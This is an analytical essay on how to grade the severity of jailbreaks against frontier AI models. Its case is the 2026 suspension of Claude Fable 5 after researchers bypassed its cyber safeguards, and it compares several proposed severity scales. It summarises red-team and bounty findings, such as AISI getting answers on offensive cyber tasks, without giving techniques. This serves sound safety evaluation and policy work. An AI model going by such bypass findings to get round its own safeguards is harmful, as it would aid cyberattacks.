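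Barton-Cooper and Gleave want programmes that run all year, cover every severe kind of misuse, and keep only harmful answers and full prompts confidential. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive and grade reports, alert all affected developers at once, and allow publication after a limited period for repairs. It would also publish how long each repair took. Computer security has had a similar body since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's process. Participation is voluntary, so a developer could still ignore the reports.

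For now, the developer that receives a jailbreak report usually also decides how serious it is, often by criteria that the researcher who sent it can't see. Developers have a reason to choose a low grade, because a severe jailbreak contradicts their claims about their safeguards. A low grade can delay every later step of the response. Anthropic and several partners have published a shared severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, but there is no equivalent for biology. An evaluator can check whether a developer grades reports too low by having independent specialists regrade a sample of past reports, including rejected ones, without seeing the original grades.

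## Judging a jailbreak found after release

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how severe a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 was, and there was no accepted scale for rating it. The public lost access to the model for nearly three weeks.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went only to vetted partners that defend important software.

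On June 12, ten days after the president's executive order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an article from a Washington think tank, calls this the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The ban followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. On June 26, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1.

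An order based on nationality was an odd response to a jailbreak, because a jailbreak works the same whatever the user's nationality. The order also covered Mythos 5, although the Amazon report was about Fable 5's safeguards.

### Claims and public evidence

| Claim | Source | Public support | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "highly credible trusted partner" reported the jailbreak | US administration | That description, with no technical case | The partner's report |
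| The jailbreak was narrow | Anthropic | A summary of what the model produced | Outsiders trying it on other tasks |
| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic | The names of the models it tested | A third party repeating the comparison |
| A new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | The percentage | The number of attempts, and results on variants |
| The US testing centre, CAISI, considers the safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic | One sentence in its announcement | CAISI's methods and results |

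A credible source is a good reason to investigate a report quickly, but it doesn't show how much harm the jailbreak could do. Both sides accepted that Amazon's researchers had got past a safeguard, but they disagreed about what an attacker could gain from this.

Anthropic's description became more detailed over time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on June 12, describes a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details and officials had supplied only "verbal evidence", though the company had seen a report that it believed was behind the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30 after two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

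To judge the severity, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If the comparison is accurate, attackers gained nothing new from those outputs. But the comparison is weaker evidence about the technique itself, because Amazon's researchers may have tried it only on easy targets.

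A better test would use tasks that strong models can do and weaker ones can't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes one such set, which requires models to write working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. If Fable 5 scored about 9% with the Amazon technique, the technique would add almost nothing to what Opus 4.8 could already do. A score near 88% would mean the technique unlocked the ability Anthropic wanted to withhold. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no such ability, but its announcement gives no result from a test like this.

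The tester also has to confirm which model answered. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the system usually passes it to Opus 4.8, so someone can get an answer and wrongly conclude that they have jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic, responding to a separate public claim of a bypass, found that Fable 5 had not produced some of the researcher's examples and that the others contained only general information already in public sources.

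### Was there a universal jailbreak?

Anthropic stated on June 12 that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Three days earlier, the model's system card had quoted interim findings from UK AISI, which had tested the final launch version of the cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, AISI's testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task as an agent, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task.

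Whether these findings contradict Anthropic depends on the definition of a universal jailbreak. The system card defines it as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks, and Anthropic's test tasks ranged from a few actions to long sequences of them. AISI's jailbreak worked on questions in more than one area but not reliably on long tasks, so Anthropic could say that it was not universal, though a reader who thinks of a universal jailbreak as a way to get answers to many kinds of question might reasonably disagree. Anthropic's sentence is defensible but omits most of what an outsider would want to know.

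AISI's findings fit less well with Anthropic's June 30 claim that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far were minor. Anthropic wrote that they reached only requests that were probably harmless or, at worst, ambiguous, but AISI had described its questions as offensive. Anthropic may have meant only jailbreaks reported since release, or may have judged that single answers gave an attacker little help, but it didn't explain the discrepancy in its post.

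Anthropic had expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but against AISI they lasted that long only on long tasks. AISI warned that it had worked in a short period and had to adapt its methods, so the time its attacks took doesn't measure how Fable 5 compares with other models.

Other testers had much less success:

- In a public bounty, people made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak. They found two that worked on single tasks. They were attacking Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's.
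- A private bounty on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none successful.
- The testing firm Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8, with similar safeguards, to exploit a Firefox vulnerability. Adapting its approach to the launch version took five days.
- An automated attacker built by Anthropic completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

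The bounty participants could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Real attackers may be able to do both, so the bounty results probably overstate the protection. Participants found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, which by the rule of three puts the upper limit on the discovery rate at about one per 333 hours of similar work. AISI's testers had partial success in a small fraction of that time.

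An independent test by FAR.AI in July, after Fable 5 returned, had a similar result. FAR.AI combined publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks and ran them against each of four leading models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area of risk. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal attacks on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after a search costing over $14,200 per model. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum, and experts might still find universal jailbreaks in a model that meets it, as AISI had in every round of its cyber tests of GPT-5.6.

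### Four categories of use and a safety margin

In a follow-up post in July, Anthropic divided cyber requests, many of which could come from either defenders or attackers, into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
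| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, investigating an incident | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic calls the precautionary blocks its safety margin. Anthropic sets the classifier to stop some requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request has to look very safe to get through. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

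A bypass that unblocks a harmless request in the classifier's safety margin is a real failure of the classifier, but it gives the user help that Anthropic would have preferred to give anyway, unlike a bypass that produces ransomware. If a developer reports both as "one jailbreak", readers can't tell them apart. The wide margin also gives testers more harmless requests to unblock, so they will find more harmless bypasses. A simple count of jailbreaks would therefore make a cautious developer look worse than one with no margin.

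The Amazon finding is harder to classify than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic calls it a borderline case involving only routine defensive work, and finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find does belong in the low-risk category. But the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and the list published in July puts exploit development in the high-risk category. Such a demonstration may be far simpler than an exploit usable in a real attack, and Anthropic's best argument is that weaker models could write it too. That argument is about how much the output helped an attacker. An evaluator should report that as well as which rule the request broke.

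Whether finding a vulnerability counts as low-risk or high-risk depends on whether other models could have found it too, and nobody knows that until someone has found the flaw and tried the other models. A jailbreak that finds ten easy flaws in the safety margin might find a rare one on the eleventh attempt, so evaluators can't treat it as permanently harmless just because its first results were harmless.

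Anthropic later began opening the high-risk category to people it had verified. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers of access. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, was tested in each tier on ten multi-stage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. With ordinary access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. In the tier for defensive work, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. In the tier for authorised attack simulations, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

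Whether a request needs a jailbreak can depend on the account it comes from. In this test, an attacker who stole an account from the attack-simulation tier would have gained about as much as from a perfect jailbreak of the public tier, and no improvement to the public tier's classifiers would have prevented the theft.

### What "over 99%" measures

Before restoring Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

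The figure shows that Anthropic repaired the reported failure. It doesn't show how the classifier handles variants of that jailbreak, which a proper repair test would include, or other kinds of jailbreak. It also doesn't rule out success through repeated attempts. Repeated attempts matter only if the answers that get through are useful. Anthropic says they are not, but outsiders have no other evidence of this.

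When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right about the severity, the new classifier mostly changes which model finds them. If the government's concern was justified and the technique could reach harder targets, the classifier matters much more, but evaluators would need results on more than the reported technique to judge it.

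Honest users lose something in either case. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. Those users still get an answer from Opus 4.8, so they lose less than they would from an outright refusal. But readers can't judge whether the repair was worth it without the false-positive rates before and after the repair.

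CAISI's reported approval leaves these questions open because Anthropic's summary of it, "extraordinarily strong", doesn't include how long CAISI tested, which attacks it tried or how often they worked. A fuller account could have settled some of them. According to Anthropic, CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards. CAISI also had no obvious reason to flatter the company, since it belongs to the department that had imposed the controls.

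### Anthropic's draft severity scale

In its July post, Anthropic also proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for grading such findings. It had been discussing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a level.

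| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or significantly faster work by experts, with severe consequences | Existing tools can do the same, or an expert has to pick out the few good answers |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | The model does most of the work, and the user needs little skill with AI | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries |
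| Discoverability | The technique is public, or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Capability gain is about skill in cyber attacks, while ease of weaponization is about skill in using AI models. A jailbreak could greatly help a professional hacker but still require an AI specialist to operate it.

If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, however broad or well known the technique is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum rating, which graders can raise but not lower. They might raise it because the jailbreak can't be fixed soon, because it is more dangerous when combined with other known failures, or because a single output is dangerous enough by itself.

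Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in very widely used software that became public in December 2021. Suppose a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month when no other tool could. Capability gain would be high, but if the technique worked only on that one flaw, breadth would be zero, which would lower the total. Graders could still treat the finding as an emergency, because a new critical vulnerability in widely deployed software is one of the stated reasons to raise a level.

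Now suppose someone uses the same jailbreak today and the model finds the same flaw. Every scanner already detects it, so capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0. Only the available tools have changed, so a CJS level needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison.

Anthropic's evidence would also put the Amazon finding at CJS-0. CNAS reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable 5 within days. If they used a similar technique, it was not hard to discover, but this would not affect the rating once graders had scored capability gain at zero. The dispute between Anthropic and the government would depend entirely on the capability gain score.

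### The CNAS proposal

CNAS published its proposal on June 26, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. It also suggests four axes, but they divide the problem differently.

| CNAS axis | What it measures | Closest part of Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many in one area, or many across several areas | Breadth, within cyber security only |
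| Depth | Whether it works for one answer, a longer conversation or a long task by an agent | None |
| Unlocks | How dangerous the content is, and whether people could get it elsewhere | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak | Discoverability and ease of weaponization |

Depth is the most useful difference because it describes what AISI found. AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 covered several subjects but worked well only for single answers. Separate scores for universality and depth could have let Anthropic and AISI report the same finding without arguing over the word "universal". Under Anthropic's draft, a grader would have to reflect the jailbreak's lack of depth in the score for capability gain or breadth, and two graders might do this differently.

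However, Anthropic separates how easy a technique is to find from how much skill it takes to use, while CNAS combines the two. A developer would respond differently to a public technique that takes great skill than to a secret one that is easy to use. CNAS also gives no scores or rule for combining its axes, so its framework is more a list of questions than a scale.

Most of the proposal concerns who would answer those questions. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for receiving reports, reproducing each attack and its variants, testing the attack on models from across the industry and assessing its severity. The government would then choose a response proportionate to the severity, from a repair or identity checks to cutting off public access. It could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would reduce harm even if the jailbreak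 still worked.

Such a process would probably have shown within days whether Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was right. But CNAS also proposes that the same process authorise public disclosure. If officials had already suspended a model and the tests then showed that the jailbreak was minor, the officials would have a reason to delay publication, just as a developer has a reason to delay bad news. Letting an outside evaluator publish the severity scores without the prompts would avoid this.

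### The Frontier Model Forum's revision

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers only cyber security. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* notes that it strongly resembles Anthropic's draft. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that the company shaped the new version.

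The Forum scores capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from 0 to 3 each. The first two represent severity, and the other two represent likelihood. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so it has even more influence than in Anthropic's draft. A jailbreak gets the highest score for scope if it works in at least two unrelated kinds of cyber attack without redesign. That is a low bar for the maximum, since a jailbreak that works in two kinds of attack scores the same as one that works in ten.

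The Forum advises against relying on this version of the framework yet. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test it on different jailbreaks and accept comments until December 21, 2026.

### Who sets the baseline?

Both scales measure capability gain against tools people can already get, so the choice of tools can determine the result. Anthropic itself chose the comparison models for the Amazon finding. Its choice looks reasonable because it named the models and said they needed no jailbreak to find the vulnerabilities. But a developer could make a finding look harmless by comparing it with a model that only a few companies can use, or with a rival's model that someone has jailbroken.

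Jailbroken models from other companies make it harder to measure what an attacker gains from a jailbreak. Attackers can use those models, so leaving them out would exaggerate the gain. But including them means that one company's poor safeguards make every other company's failures look less severe. A universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost about $58 to find, so other developers could score many of their own jailbreaks at zero. A fair report would give the gain twice, once compared with models used normally and once compared with everything an attacker could obtain, including jailbroken models.

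The baseline also depends on the attacker. Anthropic reserves its highest score for capability gain for help that is valuable to experts, which suits a threat model of sophisticated attacks on important systems. A jailbreak that made thousands of novices competent would score lower, even though it might do more damage in total.

### Can the axes be added?

Adding the scores makes sense if each axis multiplies the risk. If every extra point on any axis made a jailbreak three times as dangerous (an invented figure), two extra points would make it nine times as dangerous, whichever axes they came from. This fits Anthropic's intention for each level to be several times as serious as the last.

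A point may not mean the same thing on every axis. For example, two very different hypothetical jailbreaks could both total 6 on the Forum's numbers. The first restores everything the unguarded model can do, across many kinds of attack, but only a well-equipped expert could find or use it, so it scores 3, 3, 0 and 0. The second gives a small advantage in a few tasks, and a novice can find and use it without much difficulty, so it scores 1, 1, 2 and 2. A power company worried about a hostile state would care far more about the first. The Forum's ceiling may separate them by limiting how much ease of use can add to a small gain, but it is safest to publish all four scores with the total.

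Zeros are also a problem when factors are added. If the factors multiply, a zero on any of them should make the whole risk zero, but in a sum it leaves the rest of the score unchanged. Capability gain therefore needs a special rule. For discoverability, the sum may be the better choice, because a jailbreak that only AISI knows about poses a tiny immediate risk, but someone else may find it next month.

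The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software, offers an alternative that avoids assuming a point on one axis equals a point on another. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the system's designers produced the current scores by first sorting about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups. They asked experts to compare examples from the groups and used the answers to rank the groups from least to most severe. Experts then decided where the boundaries between levels should fall.

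The same method looks practical for jailbreaks, because four axes with four possible scores each give only 256 combinations, slightly fewer than the number of CVSS groups. Experts could still disagree, especially if they had different attackers in mind, but their disagreement would be visible, whereas adding up the scores hides it.

Neither method records what the model is connected to. Kumari cites Microsoft's view that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. The same jailbreak is more dangerous in an agent that can act on a company's systems than in a chatbot that can only write text, so a grader would need to score it separately for each way the model is deployed.

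### Should a developer score its own jailbreak?

Anthropic was in a good position to compare models quickly, but it also had a great deal to gain from a low score in June, because its newest models were off the market until officials agreed that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic argued in its June 12 statement that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. AISI's record supports this, since by late 2025 AISI had found universal jailbreaks, which are worse, in every system it had tested. This shows that the government needed a higher threshold than "someone found a jailbreak", but not whether the Amazon finding met it.

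The rule against lowering a CJS level gives limited protection from a biased developer, who can't reduce a high score afterwards but can still give a low one to begin with. The capability gain score most needs an independent check, because a zero there ends the process before anyone looks at the other axes.

The check need not take long. The developer would give a third party the original report, the outputs and a list of comparison models. The third party would repeat the tasks on those models and others it chose, and try the jailbreak on harder tasks that the weaker models can't complete. It could then publish the four scores, the date and the names of the models without revealing the technique. The developer could start repairs during the check, using its own provisional score. If a government wanted to restrict the model before the check was finished, it could publish its own four scores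 too.
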